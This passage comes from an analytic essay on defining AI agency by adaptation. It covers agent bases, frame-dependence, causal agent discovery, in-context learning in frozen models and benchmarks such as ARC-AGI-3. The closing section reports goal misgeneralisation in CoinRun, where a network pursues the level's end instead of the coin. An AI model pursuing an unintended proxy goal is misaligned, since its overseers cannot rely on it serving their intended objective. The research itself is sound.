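for every history h that can occur. In other words, λ always does what the currently selected member of the basis would do, so we can describe λ as if it were switching between members.

The theorem says that for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. The proof is simple, and the mouse that always heads right illustrates it. Define two rules:

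- **Rule A:** head right on even-numbered runs and left on odd-numbered runs.
- **Rule B:** head left on even-numbered runs and right on odd-numbered runs.

The mouse only ever turns right, but this is what rule B requires on the first run, rule A on the second, and so on in alternation. So we can describe the mouse as switching rules after every run. The general proof numbers all possible histories and alternates between two such rules. Using three rules, four rules and so on gives infinitely many bases.

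Abel and colleagues say that an agent *reaches* a basis if, after some history, it behaves like a single member of the basis forever. They call an agent a *continual learning agent* relative to a basis if the basis generates the agent but the agent never reaches the basis. The always-right mouse never settles on rule A or rule B, so it never stops learning relative to those two rules. But if we add the rule "always head right" to the basis, the mouse has stopped learning before its first run. Adding any other agent to the basis has the same effect on that agent, because it then matches a member of the basis, itself, from the start.

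The adaptation criterion requires a system to switch policies in response to the effects of its actions. The mouse alternates between rules A and B in the same order wherever the cheese is, so its switching is not a response to those effects. If "adapts" meant only "switches between policies in some set", everything, including the rock, would adapt relative to some sets and not others.

A more contrived basis seems to avoid this reply. Let rule C be to turn right after a run that produced cheese and left after one that didn't, and let rule D be the opposite. The always-right mouse then follows rule C after each success and rule D after each failure. It follows rule C on about 70% of runs when the cheese is mostly on the right, but on only about 30% after the cheese moves to the left, so its choice of rule responds to the cheese supply. However, Kenton and colleagues measure the mouse's policy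 by recording which way it turns over many runs. This mouse turns right every time, so the apparent adaptation comes only from how we labelled its behaviour.

Abel and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that the dependence on a basis doesn't make their definition empty. First, they conjecture that any definition involving learning and convergence must refer to some arbitrary object. That might be true, but it would only show that rival definitions have the same problem. Their second and better reason is that, in practice, the way people build a system suggests a basis. For a neural network with a given architecture, each possible setting of the weights is a member of the basis, and the training algorithm is the learning rule. The designers didn't choose these to make the network look adaptive.

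The paper also reports an experiment in which a natural basis gives an informative answer. A program moves around a grid that has ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step, the grid switches to another version with probability 0.001, and the program doesn't observe which version is active. One learner always corrects its estimates by 10% of the error. Another makes smaller and smaller corrections, so its policy eventually settles. Averaged over 250 runs, the learner that kept correcting earned more reward. One could describe both learners as following fixed rules from history to action, but describing one of them as having stopped learning explains why it earned less.

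### The frame-dependence thesis

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, which shares four authors with the continual-learning paper, extends this relativity from adaptation to agency as a whole. It argues that any measurement of a system's agency requires a *reference frame*, which consists of four choices: where the system's boundary lies, which variables to use in deciding whether it is the source of its actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

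To discuss the boundary between agent and environment, the paper uses the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or of the surroundings. Similarly, we can define a learning program as its whole neural network and random number generator, or as only the last few layers, with the earlier layers counted as part of the environment. The choice can change which policy counts as optimal for the program. For adaptation, the paper relies on Zadeh and on the theorem about bases.

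Abel and colleagues then reason that agency requires all four properties, that each property depends on a choice of frame, and so agency does too. They say that this is a philosophical argument and that they have no formal proof. The argument has a gap, because a combination of frame-dependent properties need not be frame-dependent itself. Suppose a rock has a goal in some frames and adapts in others, but never does both in the same frame. Then it isn't an agent in any frame, even though both properties depend on the frame. Abel and colleagues also hedge their claims about the individual properties with phrases such as "many" and "nearly all". The argument shows that agency probably depends on the frame for many systems, but not that it does for every system.

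The two papers also differ in tone. The 2025 paper describes the choice of reference point as arbitrary. The 2023 paper, by four of the same authors, argues that the choice of basis is not arbitrary, because resources and the designer's needs constrain it. These claims are compatible if "arbitrary" means only that the mathematics allows any choice. But the stronger reading, that no frame is better than another, conflicts with the 2023 paper, and the 2025 paper itself suggests comparing principles for selecting frames.

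Kenton and colleagues accept a mild form of frame-dependence, in which whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the model includes. If a modeller leaves the cheese out of the mouse example, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the utility, because nothing in the model shows why the position matters. If the modeller leaves out the turn instead, the position becomes the decision. The two models differ on what the mouse decides and wants, but the procedure finds an agent in both. The choice between observations and environment is more serious because it can result in the procedure finding no agent.

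Recent work has developed parts of the theory but hasn't settled how to choose a frame. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) applies the agent-basis approach to risk-aware learning and describes a basis as a core set of "fixed, baseline behaviours", a description that leaves open which behaviours belong in the set. Jørgensen and colleagues' result on merging variables limits one kind of redescription, but it doesn't cover moving a sign from the observations to the environment.

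*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light*, a March 2026 seminar write-up by SensorimotorAI, treats the meaning of adaptation as an open question. It reports a proposal by Mani Hamidi of the University of Tübingen to model adaptation on evolution, combining improvement within a niche with the open-ended production of new variants. SensorimotorAI concludes that "adaptation" needs a precise definition as much as "agent" does, and that perhaps neither term can be defined precisely without the other.

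If so, defining agents by their adaptation would be circular. The causal definition avoids this by defining adaptation through the results of experiments, without using the word "agent". Hamidi's proposal may also bring back the relativity, since the algorithms he draws on sort variants by features of their behaviour, and someone has to choose those features.

### Fixing the variables

Tom Everitt has defended the causal approach by arguing that defining a variable requires a procedure for measuring it, which all observers would agree on, and a procedure for setting it. The variables together make up a frame. Within a frame, he regards causal relations as objective, because anyone who sets and measures the same variables will find the same distribution of results. If a person's judgment of whether a cube is purple differs from a sensor's reading, the two may come from different measurement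 procedures and therefore concern different variables.

In the mouse example, someone who counts the sign as an observation is thinking of turning it round for a single run, while someone who counts it as part of the environment is thinking of permanently moving the cheese supply and the sign together. These are different experiments, so the two answers don't contradict each other. This is a good reply to the charge that the causal definition gives two answers to one question.

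A causal model doesn't determine which question to ask. Everitt points out that every language has the problem of connecting words with things, so causal models are no worse than ordinary English in this respect. That seems right about "purple", since people who disagree about whether a cube is purple can usually settle it by looking again. The point is less reassuring about "policy", because two engineers can agree on every measurement of a relay controller and still disagree about whether it has one policy or many.

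Repeated play offers a way to choose between the descriptions. Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse that can adapt its rule based only on previous runs. What it sees during the current run is then an input, and what it has retained from earlier runs is part of its policy. A mouse that reads the sign on each run therefore has a fixed policy, while a mouse that has no sign and heads left because it found cheese there last week has changed its policy. This matches the ordinary distinction between looking and learning, and the experimenter doesn't have to decide arbitrarily which variables are inputs and which are part of the policy.

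Whether a fixed rule counts as a changing policy depends on the agreed length of a run. Suppose someone shows the mouse the sign every morning, takes it away, and then puts the mouse on the ice fifty times. If a run is one trip across the ice, the sign came before the run, so the mouse has a new policy on each morning when the sign has moved. If a run is a whole day, the sign is an input at the start of the run, and the mouse's policy never changes. In a laboratory, the experimenter usually settles this by resetting everything after each trial. Nobody resets a person or a firm in this way, and for a language model it is unclear whether a run should be one reply or a whole conversation.

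### Empty or incomplete

One option is to accept the relativity, as Abel and colleagues do, and always state the frame along with the verdict. That would be a poor option if we could get any verdict we liked for every system by changing the description, because the criterion would then be empty.

Relabelling variables doesn't make the rock or either mouse an agent, provided that we measure policies by what the systems do and apply the influence test with a full range of experiments. The rock and the mouse that always goes right stay the same whatever happens around them, whether we call those changes "observations" or "environment". The mouse that follows the sign can look adaptive if we consider only the cheese supply, but it fails when someone changes the ice.

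For systems that do respond appropriately, such as the mouse that combines p and q, the criterion is incomplete. It doesn't specify which information counts as an input, and whether a system meets the criterion depends on that choice. Similarly, a car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but speed limits still make sense because everyone measures against the road. For agency, no single choice of inputs suits every purpose, as Floridi also suggested with his levels of abstraction, but a particular purpose may be enough to settle the choice.

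For the safety purposes that Kenton and colleagues have in mind, it may not matter much whether we call it a new policy or an old rule with a new input. Someone who worries that a content recommender manipulates its users wants to know whether it would recommend different content if its recommendations affected users' opinions differently. If it would, the worry is the same under either description. Reporting which changes a system responds to would therefore be more informative than answering yes or no. We could say, for example, that a mouse responds when the cheese is moved and the sign is accurate, but not when ice reverses the effect of its turns.

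The incompleteness creates a practical danger because we can always describe an adaptive system as following a larger fixed rule. A developer who wanted to show that a product was not an agent could therefore count everything it learns as an input. It is much harder to get the opposite verdict by relabelling alone. So a finding that a system is not an agent needs more scrutiny than a finding that it is, and it means little without a list of the changes that the modeller treated as inputs.

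## When the designer, evolution or training does the adapting

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. If the thermostat is set to 20°C and the room is at 19°C, the thermostat switches the heater on and keeps it on as the room gets colder. It never changes its rule, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent. However, if its designers had known that heaters cool rooms, they would probably have built a thermostat that switches the heater on when the room is too warm. The thermostat together with its *creation process* (the design, training or evolution that gave it its policy) would therefore have adapted, so this larger system is an agent on the causal definition.

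The two verdicts are compatible because they concern changes at different times. Rewiring a heater in a finished house happens too late to affect the thermostat's design, but designers can account for a change in how all heaters work if they are told before they start. How heaters work when the thermostat is designed and how they work after it is installed are therefore separate variables, and the thermostat's policy responds only to the first.

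Including the creation process helps explain why some objects suit their purpose. Imagine that a plumber cuts a stone plug to fit a pipe, and an identical rock happens to block the pipe next to it. If the pipe had been wider, the plumber would have cut a larger plug, but the rock would have been the same size. No experiment on the two finished objects could reveal this difference, and knowing about it doesn't help predict what either object will do next. If someone widens both pipes tomorrow, water will flow past both objects.

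Roman Leventov, commenting on the paper, thought most readers would find it strange to call a system together with its creation process an agent, because they think of agents as physical things. A thermostat together with its creation process might include a factory that closed years ago and engineers who have since died. He accepted that some philosophical systems allow objects spread out over time like this. A more serious worry is that the larger system is too easy to call an agent, because it includes the designers, who are people, and so already contains agents. Calling it an agent is informative only if we also identify what the designers were adjusting and for which outcome.

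### Three models of a thermometer

A designer's adaptation can show up in a causal graph as if it belonged to the product. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not:

blueprint → thermometer → correctness

Three people model this process, and each includes different variables. The procedure labels the variables differently for each of them.

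| Variables included | Decision variable | Utility variable |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

When the model includes all the variables, the designer would draw a different blueprint if builders read blueprints by a different convention, or if people measured temperature on a different scale. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, changing the scale leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer becomes the decision. Its mechanism variable, which in the full model described how blueprints become thermometers, now describes which thermometers get made. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the designer seems to want a certain kind of thermometer for its own sake.

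Kenton and colleagues consider all these labels reasonable, but the model without a blueprint is easy to misread. It contains a decision variable called "thermometer", although the thermometer decides nothing and the person who does decide isn't in the model. A finished Celsius thermometer will still show Celsius if someone takes it to a country that uses Fahrenheit. An analyst could misread a model of an AI system in the same way, so after finding that the system's output is a decision variable, the analyst still has to ask whether the system would have responded to the change or only its developers would.

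### Reflexes, ants and "proper agents"

For living things, evolution takes the place of the designer. When Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, Tom Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He therefore thought it reflects a decision by evolution and inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He gave the same answer about an ant that fights to defend its queen.

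Evolution is a much less reliable source of adaptation than a designer. A designer can respond to a change after only reading about it, whereas natural selection responds only after the change has affected which individuals survive and reproduce, and only if better variants happen to arise. People still get goosebumps in the cold, which biologists usually explain as a leftover from ancestors with enough fur for the reaction to trap warm air. The reflex has persisted long after it lost that effect. So even if we count evolution as part of the system, we can't safely assume that a reflex would have been different if its effects had been different.

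Everitt also suggested a category of "proper agents", whose agency isn't merely inherited from the process that made them. A human would qualify, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He thought the ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, and he described his ideas as half-developed. One way to make this precise is to require that a proper agent adapt its policy to changes that occur after its creation process has ended. A thermostat's creation process ends at the factory, so the rewired heater is a fair test, which the thermostat fails.

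For animals that learn, it is harder to say when the creation process ends. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes experiments in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and the experimenters then make the food worthless to it. Rats press the lever less after moderate training, but often keep pressing after extensive training. According to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), such persistent actions are habitual, meaning that a cue triggers them whatever the outcome is now worth. These experiments change the value of the outcome but not the effect of the lever, so they are similar to the causal test but not the same. Still, they suggest that an animal can be a proper agent with respect to a behaviour early in training and stop being one later, while remaining flexible in everything else it does.

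### Dennett's ladder

Daniel Dennett ranked creatures by how they come to behave well, and MacDermott and colleagues use his ranking to distinguish kinds of adaptation. They contrast a species whose fur becomes warmer through evolution with a person who feels cold and fetches a coat. The table extends this example to every level of Dennett's ranking.

| Kind of creature | Adapts by | What changes | A response to colder winters |
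|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Evolution | The lineage | Later generations have thicker fur |
| Skinnerian | Experience | The individual | An animal returns to a hollow where it stayed warm |
| Popperian | Planning | The individual | An animal collects bedding before the first frost |
| Gregorian | Learning from others | The individual | A person hears the forecast and packs a coat |

The ladder is better than simply choosing whether to include the creation process. MacDermott and colleagues propose making mechanism interventions at different timescales and measuring how quickly and how well a system responds. They would judge the quality of the response by comparing the system's performance with and without the change. We can then say that a species responds to colder winters over thousands of years and a person within minutes, without first deciding which of them is the agent.

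Adaptation at higher rungs is usually faster, but not always. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug within days, while a person may need years to give up a habit that no longer works. The rung also doesn't determine which changes a system can handle. An animal that can plan a new route around a fallen tree may be unable to stop flinching at a harmless noise.

MacDermott and colleagues place language models on the Gregorian rung because people can teach them things in a prompt and because they learn a great deal from human writing during training. Only what a model learns from a prompt is evidence that the finished model adapts. Training on human writing happens before the weights stop changing, so it is part of the process that creates the model.

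### A thermostat formed by chance

Suppose a landslide in a scrapyard happens to throw metal and wire together into a perfect copy of a factory-made thermostat. Someone finds it and connects it to a heater. It keeps the room at 20°C, and if the heater starts to cool the room, it fails in the same way as the original. The only difference is that if heaters had worked differently, the factory would have built its thermostat differently, but the landslide would have produced the same object. Donald Davidson's 1987 example, in which lightning in a swamp produces an exact physical copy of him by chance, has the same structure.

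The causal definition gives a consistent answer as long as we specify which system we are judging. Neither device is an agent on its own. The factory thermostat together with its designers is an agent, but the copy together with the landslide that produced it is not, because a landslide doesn't respond to what thermostats are useful for. The idea that a device inherits agency from its makers is harder to defend, because it implies that two physically identical devices differ in their agency and that no test on either could detect the difference.

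A defender of inherited agency could reply that history often matters in this way, since a forged banknote may be physically identical to a real one and still be worthless. But a banknote's value depends on what a central bank has promised, whereas people usually ask whether something is an agent in order to understand what it will do. History is useful evidence of that. If we can't open a device, knowing that engineers designed it to control temperature gives us some reason to expect it to work at temperatures nobody has tried. Once we know that the copy has the same wiring, we learn nothing more about its behaviour from its history.

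Proper agency doesn't have this problem. Davidson's copy would respond to changed circumstances as quickly as Davidson would, so it would be a proper agent from its first moment, despite having no upbringing or ancestors. Proper agency therefore seems the better notion for describing a particular device or animal. The creation process is more relevant to explaining where a policy came from and predicting what the next model will be like.

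### Is a frozen network like a thermostat?

Kenton and colleagues treat trained networks the way they treat thermostats. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning have a policy that is frozen after training, so they would follow a different one only if someone retrained them in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the learned policy by itself.

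*Online State-Representation Adaptation under Synthetic Interaction-Cue Remapping* (2026) compares two simulated learners that started with the same knowledge of which cues indicated which situations. The experimenters then changed what the cues meant, and let one learner keep updating while freezing the other's coefficients. Over the last 20 of 100 episodes, the updating learner chose the right action 93% of the time and the frozen one 65%. The actions had the same payoffs as before, so the experiment didn't test the adaptation criterion, but it illustrates how freezing can affect a system that can store new information only in its coefficients.

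Many networks have somewhere else to store it. Dalcy, another online commenter on the paper, argued against the frozen-policy claim with a series of cases:

- **A policy that always goes left.** Its training environment had three squares, with the cheese always on the left. When the cheese moves to the right, the policy still goes left. Dalcy agreed that this isn't an agent.
- **A policy that looks for the cheese.** It had the same training but can see the squares, and it learned to head for wherever the cheese is. When the cheese moves, it goes the other way. Dalcy thought it was right to call this an agent.
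- **A language model with fixed weights.** It controls a body in a simulated world. Someone lowers the strength of gravity, and the model notices, reasons about the change and moves differently. Dalcy thought this was clearly an agent.

The policy that looks for the cheese is a weaker example than Dalcy suggests. Like the mouse that follows a sign, it responds to where the cheese is, but perhaps not to the effects of its own movements.

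The language model is harder to dismiss, because lower gravity changes the effects of its movements. Dalcy traced the disagreement to what we call the policy, which is the problem of redescription again. Knowing that the weights are frozen doesn't solve this problem, because the model can still settle on a different way of moving after watching a few jumps.

Everitt has himself co-written a paper that takes the more generous view. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), the system receives a description σ of how the environment has shifted and follows the policy

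π(decision | observations, σ).

This single function can stay the same forever, but the paper counts the system as adapting if its decisions remain good across the shifts. The paper's main result is that any system that can adapt in this way to a wide enough range of local shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. That result would make little sense if a fixed function could never adapt, so the frozen-policy claim is best read as being about networks that receive no information about the change or can't use it.

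### Learning from context

Researchers call learning of this kind *in-context reinforcement learning*. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, define it as using the history of an interaction to choose better actions while the network's parameters θ stay fixed. The policy is

π_θ(action | observation, context).

The context may contain earlier actions, their rewards, or notes about them. To meet the definition, the model has to use such evidence to improve its later decisions, not just respond to a prompt.

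Walking robots are an unusually direct case because the same motor command has different effects on different bodies. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a single network that controls robots of many shapes and uses its recent experience to adapt to an unfamiliar one. In one set of tests, the network had five seconds to adapt before the evaluation began. On rough ground, with robots that varied more than those in training, every shape survived better when the network had longer to adapt. But its training had already covered a wide variety of bodies, so the tests show adaptation within a range its designers had largely prepared it for.

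*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests how far a frozen network can generalize beyond its training. The network was trained to predict the results of actions under several mechanisms one at a time, then tested on pairs of mechanisms it had not seen combined. Its accuracy rose from 31.6% with no context to 69.3% with the longest context. It did worse with an entirely unfamiliar rule, under which a gate blocked sideways movement. Even with context, it often predicted that things would pass through the gate. Predicting consequences is only part of adapting to them, but in another environment the network's success at reaching goals also improved.

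A model given a record of its past actions and rewards may use the rewards or merely copy the actions. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) studies frozen language models whose context lists each earlier attempt with its reward. The model's policy changes as the list grows, but the paper concludes that this process is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. This matters for the adaptation criterion because a model that copies its earlier actions will seem to learn as long as most of them were good, but might go on copying them if they stopped working.

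The task streams that Mirtaheri and colleagues gave to a frozen model raise a similar concern. With records of earlier attempts in its context, the model examined its surroundings less. On the final task of one stream, it submitted an answer immediately on every attempt, while the version without records always queried the database first. Skipping the query saves time when the environment hasn't changed, but it also removes the step that might reveal a change.

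### Games with unknown rules

The best-known recent tests of learning within a task are games whose players have to discover the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark of such games, in which nobody tells the player the objective or gives any instructions. As *VISTA* (2026) describes them, each game has several levels that share their basic mechanics, and later levels add new objects or constraints. The scoring rewards efficiency. According to *Schema* (2026), a model's credit for finishing a level is

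(human actions ÷ model actions)²,

up to a limit of 1.15, where the human count comes from people playing for the first time. If a person needs 20 actions and a model needs 40, the model gets a quarter of the credit. Trying actions at random therefore earns very little, even if it eventually works.

The results depend heavily on what the model can retain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when two settings were changed so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and could condense a long history instead of losing it. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

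Later models' scores also depend on the setup around the model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard setup that lets a model keep notes. It scored 99.9% when connected to the benchmark differently, according to EconoTimes (2026). NVIDIA (2026) raised the score of Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% by placing it inside a larger system.

Each comparison uses the same model with different surrounding software. So the system that learns the game is the network together with its retained context and the software that manages it. A boundary around the network alone leaves out much of what changes during play. Including the notes and software is more practical than grouping a thermostat with designers who left long ago, because the network, notes and software are all in use during the test.

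*DiG-bench* (2026) describes text games that imitate five of these games. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of all five imitations without being given the rules, which suggests that much of the originals' difficulty came from seeing and reasoning about the grids rather than from discovering the rules.

The games are good evidence that a system with frozen weights can learn what its actions do and use that knowledge, but weaker evidence about how it would respond if those effects changed. The basic mechanics of a game stay the same from level to level, so a player that learned them once and never reconsidered could still get a perfect score. Run and Ding argue that, across the field, success on unfamiliar tasks doesn't establish that a system can recover after a change, because recovery also requires recognising which earlier evidence is out of date.

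### When actions stop having their usual effects

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested seven language models on computer tasks altered so that the usual approach no longer worked. For example, a model may assume that it can save a file in a certain directory, which the altered task makes read-only. The same command now has a different effect, and the instructions don't mention the change. The researchers kept an altered task only if the original solution failed and another one worked.

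On the largest set of 140 tasks, the models succeeded 84.1% of the time on average before the alteration and 53.4% after it, so they adapt imperfectly. But a model that kept to the original solution would have failed the altered tasks, and the models very rarely succeeded by avoiding the altered part. Most of the successes after the alteration therefore seem to be real cases of frozen networks finding new means to the same end.

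The study also measures noticing a change separately from responding to it. When the instructions disclosed the alteration, the models recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. But failing to notice the change was only part of the problem. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was different in about 80% of their attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The distinction would matter for the causal test, which requires that the system can learn of the change. Grok-4.20 usually had the information it needed, so its failures count against its agency, unlike Mr Jones's ignorance of his new turf.

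These alterations were in place from the start of each attempt, so they went against what the models had learned in training. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changed the rules partway through. A model sees a series of cases, each described by several numbers, and chooses among four actions of increasing strength. A hidden rule determines how strong the action should be. In a security task, for instance, heavy traffic might call for a stronger response. The model can test imaginary cases to work out the rule. Then, without warning, one relevant factor stops mattering, another replaces it, and a third starts to have the opposite effect.

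This is close to what the adaptation criterion requires. A model that responds to each case can vary its actions while following one rule, but after the change that rule earns less, so the model has to replace it. Wang and colleagues scored the choices so that random ones would get 0% and perfect ones 100%. Six of the eight models did clearly better than chance before the change, and these six lost 26.9 points on average immediately after it. They later regained part of the loss but finished 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

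No system can respond to an unannounced change before seeing any sign of it, so the immediate loss is not a failure to adapt. The same applies to the drop of about 36 points that *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), a study of 20 models, found on the first task affected by a change. Later performance is more revealing. Some of the later recovery in Wang and colleagues' experiment could come from learning more about the unchanged parts of the rule, so they also asked the models to describe the rule before and after the change. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of the episodes where a comparison was possible.

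The models had the most trouble with reversals, in which a familiar factor starts to have the opposite effect. In 17.7% of episodes, they identified which factor had replaced another but missed the reversal. They identified the reversal but missed the replacement in only 4.1%. A reversed factor is much like a heater that has started to cool the room, so in some episodes the models made roughly the same mistake as the thermostat. Unlike the thermostat, they often corrected it, and the best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, identified most of the changes.

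The experiment still isn't the full causal test, because the influence test would also need a version in which all four actions earn the same reward whatever the case, and Wang and colleagues' main conditions don't include one. Their results are good evidence that a frozen network can change its policy, but they don't settle whether these models would qualify as agents on every part of the causal definition.

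### Training a system to adapt

Whether a finished network adapts depends partly on how its developers trained it. The habits of over-trained rats suggest that more training could make a network less flexible. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* proposes testing this by training one copy of a language-model agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then making the reward worthless and seeing which copy keeps pursuing it. Researchers could tell the agents about the change or let them discover it in a separate phase. The paper warns that behaviour alone would prove little, because a simple task can have many solutions, so researchers would also need to intervene on the agents' internal workings.

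Singh and colleagues showed that a model's success on altered tasks depends on what it is trained on. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning on unaltered computer tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on unaltered tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones, so the gap widened. When they instead used an equally large training set in which half the tasks were altered, the model did about as well on unaltered tasks and succeeded on 27.6% of altered ones. None of the test tasks had appeared in training.

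So the ability to adapt after training can itself come from training, and a proper agent can owe as much to its creation process as a thermostat does. Similarly, designers who expected people to tamper with heaters could build a thermostat that runs the heater for a minute, checks whether the room has become warmer or colder, and chooses its switching rule accordingly. If someone then rewired the heater, this thermostat would adapt by itself, and we wouldn't need to ask what its designers would have done.

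## Agents that would fail the test

A person can act for a reason and still do exactly the same thing after the effects of her actions change. If the adaptation criterion then does not count her as an agent, it is wrong. Some of these errors come from poorly chosen experiments, and better experiments would correct them, but others cast doubt on the criterion itself.

### When the same action is always best

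Suppose an experimenter leaves the ice at p = 0.75 and can vary the cheese supply only between q = 0.6 and q = 0.95. Heading right then succeeds at least 55% of the time and heading left at most 45%, so a mouse that cares only about cheese should head right at every setting. The experimenter finds no mechanism edge and can't distinguish this mouse from the always-right mouse. More runs or finer steps within the range wouldn't help, and neither would varying the ice as well, as long as p stayed above 0.5.

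People face the same situation when one of their options is *dominant*, meaning it is best whatever everyone else does. In some auctions, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who values a painting at $100 should bid $100 however her rivals behave. Bidding more would change the outcome only if it won her the painting for more than $100, and bidding less only if it lost her the painting when she could have had it for less than $100. If an experimenter changed her rivals' bidding and told her, she would still bid $100. But if the rules changed so that winners paid their own bids, she would bid less, because she would gain nothing by winning at $100.

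The correctness theorem of Kenton and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming unrestricted interventions. The experimenter can then always put the cheese on the left (q = 0), so that heading right succeeds only 25% of the time and the mouse switches to heading left. One such switch is enough to establish an edge.

This repair requires someone to make the extreme changes, which is easy with cheese but hard with most things people care about. To find out whether a company obeys a safety law because of the fines, one might have to abolish the fines. The theorem also assumes that agents choose the best policy after every intervention, and unrestricted interventions make that assumption more demanding. The mouse must then do well even in conditions no mouse has ever met, where a real one might freeze, whereas a narrow range of interventions would test it only in fairly familiar conditions.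 Experiments alone can never show that a system would not adapt unless they include the extreme changes.

### Agents that don't know, or learn too slowly

The formal test excuses a system that had no way to learn of the change, but it is hard to say whether that excuse applies to some animals. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this is usually over the sea, but street lamps can lead them inland. A hatchling can't be told what the lamps are, and it may not survive to try again. It could be an agent that doesn't know its situation has changed, or it could be following a rule that no information would alter.

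If the criterion excuses every failure to adapt that comes from ignorance, even a rock passes. A rock never learns of any change, such as someone widening the pipe, so it is trivially true that it would adapt to every change it learned of. The criterion therefore has to require at least one change that the system can learn of and would respond to. The rock fails that version, and the hatchling may fail it too, at least for its crawl to the sea.

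Slow learners cause a different difficulty. Suppose a mouse has made 1,000 runs at the original settings, always heading right, and estimates its chance of success by averaging over its whole life. The average is about 0.70. Then the cheese moves and the true chance falls to 0.30. After n more runs, the average is

(700 + 0.3n) ÷ (1,000 + n),

which falls below 0.5 only when n exceeds 1,000. A mouse that averaged over just its last 20 runs would switch after a little more than ten.

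Kenton and colleagues measure a policy after learning has settled, but the slow mouse appears settled from the start. An experimenter who gave it 500 runs would see no change and might reasonably stop. At one run a day, the mouse would probably die of old age before its behaviour changed. It still meets the criterion because it would adapt given enough time, so a negative result means little unless the experimenter reports how long the test lasted.

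### Rules and commitments

Some people follow a rule whatever the consequences. Suppose Maria never lies. She gives the same answers whether an experimenter rewards or punishes her for telling the truth. If those are the only consequences that vary, her answers don't count as decisions under the test, although she is obviously an agent.

A defender might reply that Maria values keeping the rule as a consequence, so "kept the rule" is her utility variable. But as with the woman who returns a book because she promised to, this leaves an experimenter no causal effect to vary. Kenton and colleagues also advise modellers to choose logically independent variables, so that no value of one rules out a value of another, whereas "lied" rules out "kept the rule".

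A better reply is that Maria adapts how she keeps her rule. At home she nods to say yes. In Bulgaria a nod traditionally means no, and if she knew this, she would shake her head instead. She changes her movement when its meaning changes, and if nobody could see her, she would have no reason to make either movement. Her utility variable is then something like whether the listener receives a true answer, which is an effect of her movement. In the same way, a strict vegetarian orders a different soup when the cook starts using beef stock. People of principle can pass the test because they adapt how they keep their principles, even if nothing would change the principles themselves. Only a rule about a bare movement, such as always turning right, leaves nothing to adapt. Something that followed only rules of that kind would be hard to tell from the mouse that always turns right, and it is less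 obvious that we should call it an agent.

Commitments that work by influencing other people are a more serious problem. Suppose a shop reports every thief to the police, who always arrive too late to recover the goods. The reports themselves bring the shop nothing, but thieves who know of the policy steal less. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar abstract case, in which the first agent's decision affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's decision affects both utilities. Their procedure correctly labels the second agent's decision and utility but treats the first agent's as chance variables, so it would identify the thief as an agent but not the shop.

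The shop fails the test because the experimenter holds the thieves' policy at one setting or another while testing the shop's response. The shop's own policy then can't influence the thieves' policy, so the shop has no reason to prefer one policy over another. Yet the shop may be thoroughly calculating, and might stop filing reports as soon as thieves stopped caring about them. Kenton and colleagues leave open how to extend the procedure to such agents. Counting the effects of a system's policy as well as those of its individual acts would repair the informal criterion.

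Training can also make a system unresponsive to particular changes. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that some common learning methods produce policies that ignore certain changes to the system's actions, while others produce policies that adapt to them. A policy that ignores those changes may still respond to others, so ignoring them is weak evidence against agency.

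### The coin that moved

A system sometimes seems to have a different goal from the one the experimenter intended. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021; conference version 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the network still steered the character skilfully to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to use them for a different goal.

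The network still collected many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their network got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that always moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the difference may come entirely from the network being better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the network's character jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind the character.

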